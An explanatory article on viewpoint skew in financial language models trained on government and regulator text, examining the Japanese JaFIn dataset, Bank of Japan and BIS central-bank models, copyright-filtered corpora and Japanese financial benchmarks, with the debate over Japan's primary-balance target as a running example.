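# Viewpoint skew in financial language models trained on government and regulator sources

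## Why financial models are trained on official documents, and what viewpoint skew means

A financial language model is a language model that developers have adapted to questions about money, such as tax, pensions, banking, securities and public budgets. Much of the text they use comes from official sources, meaning documents that a ministry, central bank, regulator or other public authority publishes in its own name. These documents are usually accurate about rules and definitions, but the people who write them work for the bodies whose policies they describe. A model trained mostly on such documents may learn the writers' judgments along with the facts.

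One sample entry in *JaFIn* (Tanabe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024), a Japanese training dataset that draws mostly on government websites, includes the question "What is the primary balance? What does it reveal?" The answer is accurate and comes from a page of frequently asked questions at Japan's Ministry of Finance. The primary balance is tax and other revenue minus all spending except the cost of servicing the national debt, and it shows how far current revenue covers current policy spending.

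A critic of fiscal targets would want to go on. Blanchard and Tashiro (2019), in *Fiscal Policy Options for Japan*, point out that Japanese governments had been promising a primary surplus since 1999 without delivering one, and they doubt that it was the right goal. Their argument starts from the arithmetic of public debt:

$$\Delta d = (r - g)\,d - s$$

Here *d* is debt as a share of GDP, *r* the interest rate on that debt, *g* the growth rate of the economy and *s* the primary surplus. When *r* is below *g*, the first term is negative and the debt ratio shrinks without any surplus. With debt at 150 percent of GDP and *r* 1.5 points below *g*, a government can run a primary deficit of a little over 2 percent of GDP indefinitely without raising the ratio. A deficit of 3 percent would raise the ratio toward 200 percent, where it would settle. Private demand in Japan was weak and interest rates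 could hardly go lower, so Blanchard and Tashiro thought the country might need primary deficits for a long time.

Japan's Ministry of Finance responds in its *Japanese Public Finance Fact Sheet* (2026) that it is uncertain whether interest rates will stay below growth, and that a primary surplus is important for bringing the debt ratio down steadily. Informed people disagree about whether a surplus is needed. A model can give the definition without taking a side, but it takes one if it answers "what does it reveal?" only with the need for a surplus.

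### From base model to financial model

Developers start from a base model, which here means the model before any financial training. It has learned by predicting the next word across a very large and mixed body of text. Several steps can follow, but few developers use all of them.

In continued pretraining, a model keeps learning to predict words, now in plain financial documents. Wang and Levy (2024), in *BeanCounter*, did this with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a collection of 159 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. They retrained two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, and compared each with its base model. The retrained versions produced 18 to 33 percent less toxic text. They also improved by up to about 4 percent on two finance tasks, identifying names in a text and judging the sentiment of financial news, according to *Specialized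 Data Could Improve AI*, an account from Chicago Booth, the authors' business school.

The next step is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. This teaches a model that could only continue a text to respond to questions.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap method for either kind of training. The developer freezes the model's existing weights, the numbers that fix its behavior, and learns only a correction to them. For a weight matrix *W* the result is

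$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA$$

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *k* columns, *A* a short, wide one with *k* rows, and α a constant that scales the correction. Tanabe and colleagues set *k* to 8 and α to 16. For a square matrix with 2,048 rows, a *k* of 8 means training about 33,000 numbers in place of 4.2 million, which is why a university group with modest hardware can build a financial model at all.

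Retrieval does not change a model's weights. When a user asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages before it answers. A one-sided collection can still produce one-sided answers, but the operator can see which passages the model received and quickly add others. Text used in training is much harder to trace or remove.

### Why builders choose official text

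Tanabe and colleagues chose government websites because they wanted accurate information, but they concede that the dataset "may lack critical viewpoints on financial systems." They did not test whether those viewpoints are missing or whether a model trained on the dataset would lack them too.

Wang and Levy give a fuller argument for why text filed with a regulator should be reliable, although companies wrote their material, so it is not strictly official text. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the filings, and people harmed by a false filing can seek redress. The SEC also publishes its enforcement actions against fraudulent firms, which Wang and Levy used to move some 300 million tokens into a separate file. These safeguards are a good reason to trust a profit figure, but they do not require a company to include its critics' views, and a ministry has no such obligation on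 its FAQ page either. The experiments measured toxicity and skill at finance tasks, so the claim of greater factual accuracy rests on the legal setting.

Rules also change, and the body that changes them is usually the first to publish the new version. In July 2026 Japan's Cabinet replaced its goal of a primary surplus in a single year with a steady fall in the debt ratio over several years (Japan Today, 2026, *Japan OKs economic policy blueprint focused on aggressive spending shift*). The primary balance remains an "indicator to be checked" (quoted in Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026). The Cabinet's guidelines are the obvious source for a model builder who wants the current target. Whether the change was wise is a separate question. Critics told Japan Today's reporters that inflation makes a debt ratio easier to cut because it raises nominal GDP. OMFIF's *Japan shifts to a new fiscal anchor*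 (2026), a commentary from a think tank on central banking, describes the new approach as closer to modern macroeconomic thinking but raises doubts about its credibility.

Official documents are used in large part because they are convenient. Ministries and regulators have already written thousands of questions and answers for the public, which is the format instruction tuning needs. Tanabe and colleagues had to cut links and side remarks and replace phrases such as "this site" with the ministry's name. Where a page only explained a term, they wrote a question to fit it and drew the answer only from the page. That rule keeps out errors, but it also keeps out anything the ministry had not mentioned.

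The last reason is copyright. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built *MixtureVitae*, a training corpus of 211 billion tokens, to keep legal risk low, and they put government works in a separate low-risk tier. US federal works generally carry no copyright. For about 11 billion tokens from other governments' websites, they rely on US fair use and European copyright exceptions for text mining. They argue that governments publish these pages to inform the public and rarely sell them, so a free dataset harms no market. They filter out pages with notices such as "All Rights Reserved," but still advise users to consult a lawyer.

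These reasons are unrelated to viewpoint, but a licence filter may still affect it. Ministries' pages pass the filter easily, unlike newspaper columns, most books and many journal articles, where critics of ministries tend to write. This is an inference from the licensing rules, and confirming it would require counting critical texts before and after filtering.

Common Corpus, an openly licensed collection of about 2 trillion tokens, partly supports the inference and partly qualifies it. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, list 407 billion tokens of government, legal and financial text, a fifth of the whole. The financial part, Finance Commons, holds just over 23 billion tokens, a little more than one percent of the corpus, and they call it the largest collection of financial documents in the public domain. Official bodies wrote only some of it. About 9.7 billion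 tokens are annual reports that companies filed with the SEC. Another 9.8 billion come from the archive of the French market regulator, the AMF, and 2.8 billion from the World Trade Organization. European procurement notices and old trade-treaty papers make up the rest. Common Corpus also has many newspapers, but its large American newspaper collection stops in 1963 and so has nothing on this century's monetary policy. The corpus's 281 billion tokens of openly licensed science do provide a counterweight, because they include academic critics who publish under open licences, but a builder who uses only Finance Commons leaves most of those critics out.

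### What viewpoint skew is

Viewpoint skew is a consistent lean in a model's answers toward one party's framing or judgments, even where each stated fact is true. It differs from factual error and from outdated information. A model that counts interest payments in the primary balance has made a factual error, which can be checked on the ministry's page. A model that still gives a primary surplus in fiscal 2025 as the government's goal is out of date, though the Cabinet did set that goal in 2018 and repeated it in 2024. Formal style is not a sign of skew either, since Blanchard and Tashiro write as formally as any ministry and a chatbot could make the ministry's case in slang.

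Viewpoint skew has to be consistent across many answers to contested questions, since a single answer may leave out the critics because the user wanted one sentence. To attribute the skew to financial training, researchers also have to ask the base model the same questions, because it may already have leaned that way.

Official text could produce skew in three ways. The first is that it may leave out criticism. The official who wrote the FAQ entry on the primary balance was explaining a term and had no reason to mention economists who think the target is misguided. If hundreds of entries are written this way, the model is trained on many questions about public institutions and no objections to them.

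Skew can also enter through framing. The ministry heads one page of its fact sheet "Problems of Dependence on Public Bonds" and describes borrowing as a burden on future generations. Blanchard and Tashiro describe the same borrowing as probably the best tool for keeping up demand. The choice of measure can also tilt an answer. The ministry judges the public finances mainly by gross debt, because many government assets would be hard to sell in a crisis. For general government as a whole, gross debt was 214.5 percent of GDP in 2024. Blanchard and Tashiro prefer net debt, which subtracts the government's financial assets and was 141.7 percent. The ministry publishes both figures, but it brings up the assets to explain why they offer little reassurance. If a model were trained on that page alone, the objection that assets offset the debt would appear in its training data only with the ministry's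 rebuttal.

Finally, institutions either assess their own policies or decline to. The ministry's fact sheet has a table of fiscal targets going back to 1976, with successive target dates for a primary surplus: the early 2010s, 2011, 2020 and 2025. On a different page, the ministry states that the balance has remained in deficit. Blanchard and Tashiro, writing from outside the ministry, plot the promised paths and the actual balance on one chart and conclude from the same facts that the government failed to deliver, a judgment the ministry does not state. The problem is sharper when a central bank researches whether its own bond purchases worked, because the bank also publishes the verdict.

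How much any of this affects a financial model's answers is still a matter of inference. The experiments with JaFIn, BeanCounter and MixtureVitae measured performance on exam questions and finance tasks, toxicity, and general ability, but not viewpoint.

### Disagreement inside official text

Official documents contain a good deal of criticism and disagreement over policy. Common Corpus includes the proceedings of the European Parliament, which record opposition members' long attacks on policies in full. Audit offices report on waste in ministries, and the minutes of central banks record dissent. In Japan, the executive itself has been divided over the primary balance. In a Japanese-language fact sheet from April 2024, the finance ministry called a primary surplus necessary and said it was overly optimistic to assume that interest rates would stay below growth permanently. *Japan PM Takaichi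 signals watering down of fiscal consolidation target* (Kihara, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who took office in October 2025, has repeatedly criticised the primary balance target as out of step with global standards and a constraint on growth policy.

A technical note from the Cabinet Office's research institute (ESRI, 2014) explains the primary balance in almost exactly the words that later appear in the JaFIn entry, which illustrates how official wording can be reused. The note also mentions that international standards for national accounts do not require the figure, and that Japan publishes it because it considers the measure important for fiscal consolidation. A critic could use this point, but the FAQ entry leaves it out.

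How much viewpoint skew a model picks up depends heavily on which official pages its builder chooses. FAQ pages are probably the most uniform in viewpoint, and they are the easiest to turn into training pairs. Debates, minutes and audit reports contain far more disagreement but take far more work to convert.

For many users, though, the official answer is the right one. Someone who asks whether they must calculate and declare their own gift tax in Japan needs the tax agency's rule, which is that they must. Adding economists' objections to the tax would make the answer worse. The same is true of questions about pension ages, deposit guarantees, customs forms and the definition of the primary balance. Questions like these may well be most of what people ask a financial assistant.

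An institution's lean can also turn out to be sensible. In March 2026 Blanchard addressed the Japanese government's economic council, and the Cabinet Office put the slides on its website. Blanchard (2026), in *Japanese Fiscal Policy*, now considers it reasonable to forecast that interest rates will equal growth rates. He says Japan will need at least primary balance within a few years and suggests aiming for a small surplus. A model trained on the ministry's 2024 fact sheet would have given users one side of an unresolved dispute, but also a warning about interest rates that Blanchard, one of the policy's best-known critics, came to share.

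## JaFIn, a Japanese instruction dataset taken mostly from government websites

Tanabe and colleagues, at Hokkaido University and the University of Tokyo, compiled JaFIn by hand in 2024 because there was very little Japanese instruction data on finance. It has 1,490 questions with answers, and they put the whole file online late that year. Most of its text comes from public bodies, so it is the obvious place to look for viewpoint skew.

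### From web page to training pair

Much of JaFIn's material was already in question form, on the FAQ pages of ministries and agencies. Questions average 32 characters and answers 238, roughly a short paragraph in English. That is enough for a definition and a sentence on what the defined thing is for. Some of JaFIn's omissions are therefore due to the short answers and would occur whoever wrote them.

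The team left out administrative instructions, such as how to submit a form, because they wanted the models to learn about finance. This was reasonable, but it removed some of the least disputable text a ministry publishes. A larger share of the remaining text therefore explains what a policy is and why it exists, and those explanations are more likely to reflect the institution's framing.

The team replaced "the authority" in the page text with "the Ministry of Finance," which keeps the source visible in those sentences. But most explanations don't include their author's name, because visitors to the ministry's website already know who wrote them. For example, the printed JaFIn entry on the primary balance has a question and an explanation, with no mention of the ministry.

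Tanabe and colleagues put each FAQ question and answer into a standard template from Alpaca, an earlier English instruction dataset. The template presents the answer as the response the model should give, so tuning makes the model more likely to give the ministry's explanation as its own answer to that question.

### How many sources JaFIn really has

| Source | Samples | Share | Main subjects |
|---|---:|---:|---|
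| Ministry of Finance | 397 | 26.6% | Budget, taxes, government bonds, currency, customs, state property |
| Japan Pension Service | 355 | 23.8% | Public pensions |
| Wikipedia | 229 | 15.4% | Investment, health insurance |
| Bank of Japan | 194 | 13.0% | The bank's operations, prices, monetary policy |
| Financial Services Agency | 174 | 11.7% | Deposits, loans, insurance, investment products, cryptocurrencies |
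| National Tax Agency | 38 | 2.6% | Taxes |
| Fair Trade Commission | 37 | 2.5% | Antimonopoly Act |
| Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | 37 | 2.5% | Local government finance |
| Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare | 11 | 0.7% | Accident compensation, minimum wage |
| Japan Customs | 10 | 0.7% | Import and export procedures |
| Local Finance Bureau | 8 | 0.5% | State property |

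Public bodies supplied 1,261 of the samples, or 84.6 percent, and Wikipedia supplied the other 229. The Ministry of Finance and the Japan Pension Service together account for just over half.

Eleven names make the dataset look more varied than it is, because several of them contribute almost nothing. A standard way to correct for this is to compute an effective number of sources:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

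Here *p* is each source's share of the samples. Eleven equal-sized sources would give 11, and a single source would give 1. JaFIn's squared shares add up to 0.184, so its eleven sources are equivalent to about 5.4 equal-sized ones.

That figure still counts the Ministry of Finance and Japan Customs as separate voices, although customs is part of the ministry, as are the tax agency and the local finance bureaus. The pension service, for its part, works under the health ministry. Merging each body with its parent ministry lowers the result to about 4.8. With only two groups, official and non-official, it falls to

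$$\frac{1}{0.846^2 + 0.154^2} \approx 1.35$$

The figure of 5.4 assumes that the finance ministry and the central bank are no more alike in outlook than the finance ministry and Wikipedia, while 1.35 counts all ten public bodies as one author. Japanese institutions sometimes disagree with each other, so the right figure is probably in between. Both figures measure only where the text came from, and a single source can contain several viewpoints.

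The subjects in the table matter more than either figure. Wikipedia is JaFIn's only source written by outsiders, and the team used it only for investment and health insurance. Every sample on the national debt, monetary policy, taxation and bank supervision comes from a public body, so the grouped figure for those subjects is exactly 1.

Many of the samples are unlikely to be one-sided, though. The 355 from the pension service deal with the rules of the pension system, on which the service is usually the final authority. The finance ministry and the central bank, whose policies economists dispute most, supplied 591 samples, about 40 percent of the total. Some of those are also unlikely to be one-sided, such as the ones about currency or from the ministry's FAQ on cigarettes and salt. No published work has counted the contested questions, which would require reading the file and marking them.

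### What the team tested

Tanabe and colleagues tested whether JaFIn makes a model better at finance. They did not count critical statements in the samples or ask any of their models a contested question, so their results cannot show whether the dataset narrows a model's viewpoints.

The researchers tuned three Japanese models with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small correction to the weights. One model, with 1.3 billion parameters, came from the National Institute of Informatics, and the other two, with 1.7 and 3.6 billion, came from the company LINE. The researchers used about 85 percent of JaFIn for training and the rest to choose the best learning rate. They then evaluated each model on five tests from Hirano (2024), *Construction of a Japanese Financial Benchmark for Large Language Models*. Four use multiple-choice questions taken from professional exams or modelled on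 them, and in the fifth the model must judge whether a passage in a company's report is positive or negative about a given word.

The average scores rose for all three models, from 42.56 to 42.65 percent, from 38.42 to 39.15 and from 38.09 to 39.24. Random guessing would score 30.68. For the exam tasks, converting the published percentages back into numbers of questions gives a better idea of how much changed.

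| Task | Questions | 1.3-billion model | 1.7-billion model | 3.6-billion model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Securities analysis | 38 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Auditing | 398 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Financial planning | 475 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Securities sales | 57 | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| All exam questions | 968 | −1 | +1 | +4 |
| Sentiment (F1 score, in points) | – | −0.02 | +3.45 | −4.63 |

After tuning, each of the three models gained or lost a handful of correct answers out of 968 exam questions. The smallest model answered one fewer question correctly, but its average rose because every test counts equally. Two more correct answers on the 57-question test raised its score there by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.1 points the model lost on the other tests combined. Nearly all of the middle model's improvement came from the sentiment task. Tanabe and colleagues concluded that the tuned models outperformed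 the originals. That is true of the averages, but the margins are too small to show that JaFIn taught the models much about finance.

One of the changed answers shows how tuning can work indirectly. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had wrongly classed Japan's registration and license tax as a local tax. After tuning, it chose the correct option, which concerned gift tax. JaFIn has no entry on how people declare gift tax, but it does have one that lists the registration tax among the national taxes. Tanabe and colleagues think this entry made the model less likely to choose the wrong option, so it chose the right one. If a short list of taxes can have that effect, a repeated framing might also influence answers to questions that aren't in the dataset, although this is an inference from a single exam question.

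### Why exam scores cannot reveal skew

Hirano's software computes the probability an open model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question and takes the most probable one as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write one. One sample question asks which of four statements about the Japanese economy is incorrect. The answer is the statement that the Bank of Japan's *fiscal* policy adjusts the price level, since a central bank conducts monetary policy. An economist would pick that option whether they credit the bank's bond purchases with rescuing Japan or consider them a waste of money. The question tests, as intended, whether a model knows the difference between the two terms.

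Viewpoint skew consists largely of what an answer leaves out and how it frames the rest, and a multiple-choice answer can show neither. Exam writers also avoid contested questions, because candidates could appeal against the marking.

The sentiment task comes closer to opinion but has a similar limit. In Hirano's example, a company report states that the Japanese economy "continued to gradually recover," and the correct label for the economy is "positive." A model is marked correct for recognising the writer's tone, whether or not the economy recovered. The task does not allow "neutral" as an answer, so a model must get the 258 neutral items wrong.

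These tests may even favor a model that reproduces official wording, because many of the correct answers rest on laws and official definitions. A model's score could rise whether its skew increased, decreased or stayed the same.

### What the models wrote about a pension scheme

Tanabe and colleagues also published free-form answers to a few questions, and one looks at first like viewpoint skew. It answers "What is iDeCo?", a question about a private pension account that the Japanese government supports with tax relief. The tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model described iDeCo as a scheme "receiving a lot of attention" and ended with "I hope you will consider it." A reader who knew that the training data came mostly from government websites might well conclude that the model had learned to promote government schemes.

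However, the same model also gave a promotional answer about iDeCo before it was tuned on JaFIn. That answer included praise for the tax savings, a claim that preparing for old age this way "leads to enjoyment in later life," and a list of official websites at the end. It also wrongly described the account as a kind of life insurance. Neither answer mentions the main drawback, that savers generally cannot withdraw the money before they turn 60. The enthusiasm probably came from ordinary Japanese web pages, where banks and brokers advertise these accounts.

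The other two models' answers don't support the idea either. After tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answer described iDeCo as a pension that individuals pay into for retirement, and the 3.6-billion-parameter model's answer gave a slightly longer definition, but neither recommended it. To test for an effect, researchers would have to ask many such questions several times, before and after tuning, and compare how often the answers turn into advertising. They could also search the public data file for the phrase "I hope you will consider it."

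Models this weak are poor subjects for a test of viewpoint skew. When asked whether property tax is a national tax, the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model said that it is, although municipalities levy it. It then invented its own questions and answered one by saying that nobody needs to pay the tax. If a model cannot stay on topic for three sentences, the lack of a consistent viewpoint in its answers is weak evidence of how the same data would affect a better model. Evidence from outside finance bears on the separate question of whether a dataset as small as JaFIn can change a model's views at all.

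### Models trained on Bank of Japan text

In *Construction of Domain-specified Japanese Large Language Model for Finance through Continual Pre-training*, Hirano and Imajo (2024) continued the pretraining of nekomata-14b, a larger Japanese model with 14 billion parameters, on 370 million tokens. Their official sources were speeches and press conferences by Bank of Japan officials and the minutes of the bank's policy meetings. They also used company filings, Wikipedia articles on finance, and reports and glossaries from financial institutions.

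The 370 million tokens are not broken down by source, so the central bank's share is unknown. They are spread over 8.1 million documents, about 46 tokens each. A speech is far longer than that, so most of the documents must be very short, like the dataset's lists of company names and stock codes. The central bank's text is probably less uniform than JaFIn's, because minutes record board members who disagreed with a decision and journalists ask hostile questions at press conferences.

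The average score on Hirano's five tests rose from 43.35 to 47.16 percent. The model improved on every task, although Hirano and Imajo note that the difference is not statistically significant. They also gave the original and retrained models the same opening words and printed each continuation.

Given the opening words "The Bank of Japan," the original model listed the bank's duties and put its inflation target at around 1 percent. The retrained model gave the correct target of 2 percent, described the large program of monetary easing that the bank began in April 2013, and continued, "As a result, Japan's economy has been on a gradual recovery path." Hirano and Imajo preferred this version because of the correct target. But it also stated as fact the central bank's view that the easing caused a recovery, which is contested.

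This is only one passage, and Hirano and Imajo chose their examples because the differences were large or clear. At this stage the model could only continue a text. Many of the bank's own documents begin with "The Bank of Japan", so a good predictor should continue in the bank's style. The model might answer differently if someone asked it whether the policy worked. The original model did not mention any critics either.

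By contrast, a second example shows little sign that the central bank's text gave the model a general lean. Given the words "A weaker yen is," the retrained model first called it a positive factor for the economy, then brought up import prices, weighed exporters against importers and concluded that the effect "cannot be said to be either good or bad." The original model also named gains and risks.

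Hirano and Imajo (2024), in *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data*, merged the retrained model with a general instruction-tuned one to make a version that can answer questions. They asked it how to profit from illegal trading, which it refused to explain, and which stocks relate to semiconductors. Both are sensible questions for a financial assistant, but neither is about policy. The model is public, so other researchers could ask it whether the easing worked.

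### From official text to synthetic text

By 2026, the largest Japanese dataset of this kind took its answers from a language model instead of ministries. Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026), of the Nomura Research Institute and its Indonesian affiliate, describe it in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*. They started with a list of financial topics and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write the questions and the answers. The dataset has about 1.44 million samples, nearly a thousand times as many as JaFIn, and 9.5 billion tokens. Okochi and colleagues mention JaFIn as earlier work and note one shortcoming, that most of it lacks the step-by-step reasoning newer models produce before they answer.

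This removes the dependence on official websites but makes the dataset depend on gpt-oss-120b, which wrote practically all the answers and judged which were good enough to keep. Counted by author, the effective number of sources would be close to 1. If the model tends to explain monetary policy as a central bank would, the dataset repeats that tendency across everything it covers. Whether the model has this tendency is unknown, since Okochi and colleagues tested only for financial knowledge and dialogue quality. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, rose from 66.93 to 72.50 percent on Hirano's tests after further pretraining on financial web pages and tuning on the new data.

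### Newer Japanese benchmarks

Evaluation has had less attention in Japan than model building and text classification. In *本邦金融分野における大規模言語モデルに関するサーベイと展望*, a Japanese-language survey of 69 papers published up to March 2025, 中川, 平野 and 高野 found that most dealt with classification tasks such as sentiment, and relatively few with evaluation. None of the Japanese financial benchmarks discussed here measures viewpoint, although some of the newer ones contain parts that such a test would need.

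平野 and 今城, who also trained the Bank of Japan model, built a test of free-form answers in *金融分野に特化した複数ターン日本語生成ベンチマークの構築*. It has 360 financial tasks in twelve categories, and each task has a follow-up question. Their description of the ethics category mentions evaluation from diverse viewpoints, but GPT-4o-mini gives each answer a single mark out of ten for overall quality. A fluent but one-sided answer could score well, and a low mark would not show whether the answer was one-sided, badly written or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in their comparison, scored 9.65 on ethics, but that score is very weak evidence of how many viewpoints it offered.

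*EBISU* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge stance in 94 exchanges in which investors questioned Japanese companies. Models rate each reply from +2, a strong commitment, to −2, a strong refusal. This is difficult because Japanese executives often refuse politely and indirectly. The ratings measure the company's intention, not the model's own position on a policy. In a second task, models pick financial terms out of company reports.

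Peng and colleagues tested the Bank of Japan-trained model, which rated 2 of the 94 replies correctly, the same number as nekomata-14b, the model it was built from. Random choice among five labels would get about 19 right, so neither model was really doing the task, and the result doesn't show how central bank text affects a model. The scale could still be useful for policy questions because it shows the direction of an error. For instance, Peng and colleagues found that models trained mainly on English tended to rate the replies as more committed than comparable Japanese models did.

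Peng and colleagues also present the official origin of earlier training data as an advantage. They say the work of Tanabe's team and of Hirano and Imajo offers instructions from "authoritative entities" that keep answers in line with regulatory standards. This fairly describes what official text is good for, but Peng and colleagues do not discuss whether such text leaves out critics.

The most recent benchmark, *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), returns to exams and tests much stronger models. It contains 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams, including the accountants' exam, run by a body under the Financial Services Agency, and the tax accountants' exam, run by a body under the National Tax Agency. Without any tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 93.6. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4. General models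 now have much of the knowledge that JaFIn was meant to add, which weakens the case for training a specialised model on official text just to make it accurate.

JFinBench includes 23 essays. A grading model scores each one by the share of the answer key's main points it covers. This method could measure viewpoint coverage on contested questions if the key listed arguments from several camps. But the key lists the points an examiner wants, so a candidate who adds a well-founded objection to a tax gets the same score as one who has never heard of it.

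In a second round, Sugiura and colleagues gave the models a terminal and web access, and every score went up. The four models whose searches they examined all used e-Gov, the government's database of statutes, more than any other source. Official text therefore reaches current models' answers even without special training on it. e-Gov is the right source for a tax law exam, which tests knowledge of what the law requires. It has no information on whether a tax achieves what its designers hoped, but the exams don't cover that.

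## Language models and corpora made by financial authorities: the BIS and South Korea

Academics made JaFIn using official text they copied from public websites. In two other cases, financial authorities built the models or the training data themselves. In 2024, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution owned by central banks, trained models on central bankers' papers and speeches. South Korea's Financial Services Commission, the country's main financial regulator, began offering firms a training corpus in March 2025. Neither project measured viewpoint skew, but both authorities also wrote tests for such models, so the criteria for success in those tests matter.

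### Six models trained on central bank text

For *CB-LMs*, Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues (2024) assembled 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches from the BIS's collections. The papers take up 2.7 gigabytes and the speeches 0.34, so almost 90 percent of the text is research. Research papers can contradict current policy, which speeches usually explain or defend. Central banks often print a notice that the views in a paper are the authors' own, as the BIS does on *CB-LMs*. Central bank research still has a slant on some questions, notably on how well bond purchases worked.

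The team started from two small general models, Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa. They retrained each on the speeches, on the papers and on both together, which gave six models. The method was masked-word training, a form of continued pretraining in which the software hides random words and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(w_i \mid \text{the words around it})$$

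where *M* is the set of hidden positions and *w* the word that originally stood there. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the word the central banker wrote.

The correct answer is therefore always the author's own word, which is usually a grammatical word or a technical term. When it is a judgment, such as "effective" in a sentence about bond purchases, the model learns to predict that judgment. This follows from the method, but nobody has counted how often it happens in the BIS corpus.

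### A test of central bank idiom

To check that the retraining had worked, Gambacorta and colleagues hid a word in each of 100 phrases that central bankers use and had the models guess it. For "yield … control," the answer is "curve." The original RoBERTa got 60 right and the original BERT 53. The retrained models got about 90, and those trained on both papers and speeches improved the most.

The team published all 100 items, and the list is narrower than it sounds. "Rate," "exchange" and "monetary" are the answers to 25 of them. The only accepted answer for "expansionary … policy," "contractionary … policy" and "tight … policy" is "monetary." A finance ministry official might just as naturally say "fiscal," which would be marked wrong. For "gross … debt" the answer is "external," although in an argument about Japan's budget the missing word would be "government."

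A model therefore scores higher by absorbing the central bank's defaults. This is a sensible check on the training, since a tool for reading central bank documents should expect central bank phrases. But it is weak evidence of viewpoint skew, because critics of central banks also talk about yield curve control, and opponents of bank rescues often use "too big to fail," another item on the list. The 30 or so extra correct answers show that retraining moved the models much closer to the institution's usage, but not whether the models also adopted its judgments.

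Researchers could find out with the same technique by hiding a different kind of word. In a sentence such as "Large bond purchases were … for the economy," they would compare the probabilities of "helpful" and "harmful" before and after retraining:

$$\text{shift} = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{helpful})}{p_{\text{after}}(\text{harmful})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(\text{helpful})}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{harmful})}$$

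A consistently positive shift across many such sentences would mean that the training text had pushed the model toward the favorable verdict, because subtracting the second term removes any lean the base model already had.

### Skew in a model that only gives labels

BERT and RoBERTa convert a text into numbers, which a final layer uses to choose a label. They do not write answers, so any skew in the BIS models would appear as a lean toward certain labels.

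Gambacorta and colleagues tested this kind of labelling on 1,243 sentences from statements issued between 1997 and 2010 by the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting body. Experts had marked each sentence as hawkish (favoring higher interest rates), dovish (favoring lower ones) or neutral. The team trained each model on 80 percent of the sentences, tested it on the rest and repeated this with 30 different splits. The best retrained model labelled an average of about 84 percent of the test sentences correctly, against 81 percent for the original RoBERTa, a gain of seven or eight sentences in each test of about 249. The retrained BERT models did not clearly improve.

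A harder test used BIS analysts' summaries of 237 pieces of US monetary policy news, mostly speeches by Fed governors. The team checked its labels against futures prices, which imply how likely traders think a rate change is. If traders expect rates to rise by 0.125 percentage points and the usual step is 0.25, the market has priced in 50% of a rise. News that raised this figure by more than one percentage point counted as hawkish.

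| Model | Fed statements | News summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original RoBERTa | 81% | – |
| BIS versions of RoBERTa (best result) | 84% | 65% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tuning | 56% | 64% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, after tuning on Fed statements | 88% | – |
| ChatGPT-4, without tuning | 71% | 80% |
| Llama-3 70B, without tuning | 71–72% | 81% |

The larger general models did much better than the specialised ones on the news. The comparison is a little unfair to the BIS models, which had only about 190 summaries to learn from and perform less well on longer texts. But the general models in the table came out in 2024 or earlier and are far behind today's, so accuracy alone is now a poor reason to build a specialised classifier. Confidentiality, cost and reproducibility, which Gambacorta and colleagues also mention, are better reasons.

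These percentages don't show whether a model leans hawkish or dovish. A model that is right 84 percent of the time mislabels about 40 of 249 sentences. If 20 of those errors are too hawkish and 20 too dovish, the average tone comes out about right. If all 40 are too dovish, the accuracy is still 84 percent, but an analyst who uses the model to follow the Fed will consistently read the Fed as more dovish than it is. Counting the errors in each direction would show whether the model has such a lean.

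"Hawkish" and "dovish" labels would miss most viewpoint skew even if every label were correct. They describe opinions on the interest rate, and a loyal member of the committee can hold either. There is no separate label for an economist who thinks the Fed should have a different mandate or should never have bought mortgage bonds.

### How varied central bankers' speeches and minutes are

How much skew a model could pick up from central bank text also depends on how much central bankers differ from one another. *Mapping the space of central bankers' ideas* (Park, Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2025) analyses 19,742 speeches in English, given by almost 1,000 officials at more than 100 central banks between 1997 and March 2025. GPT-4o reduced each speech to bullet points, and a second model converted these into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. A clustering program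 then grouped the speeches from 40 major central banks without preset topics.

Most of the clusters followed region and institution. The European Central Bank (ECB) had six clusters to itself, and one of the most typical sets of words concerned fiscal policy, structural reform and European integration. The Bank of Japan's cluster centered on monetary easing. Swiss and Danish speeches focused on the exchange rate, and officials from India and Malaysia gave most of the speeches on access to banking. The choice of bank therefore strongly affects which subjects a corpus covers. The ECB and the Fed supply about a quarter of the speeches, so using the collection unchanged gives their subjects substantial weight.

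Park and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. Local names and terms, such as "franc" or "nationalbank," may have separated the groups even though the banks say similar things about policy. Alternatively, the banks' conditions and mandates may differ enough to give them different concerns.

Under either explanation, the map shows what speeches are about, not where they disagree, so two speeches about inflation can be close together and recommend opposite policies. When Park and colleagues had GPT-4o score ECB speeches from −1 for dovish to +1 for hawkish, the cluster on the inflation surge of 2022 and 2023 started out hawkish and turned dovish as inflation eased. That shift was the bank changing course as conditions changed, rather than officials disagreeing with each other. The bullet-point summaries also leave out disclaimers, where speakers normally say that their views are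 personal.

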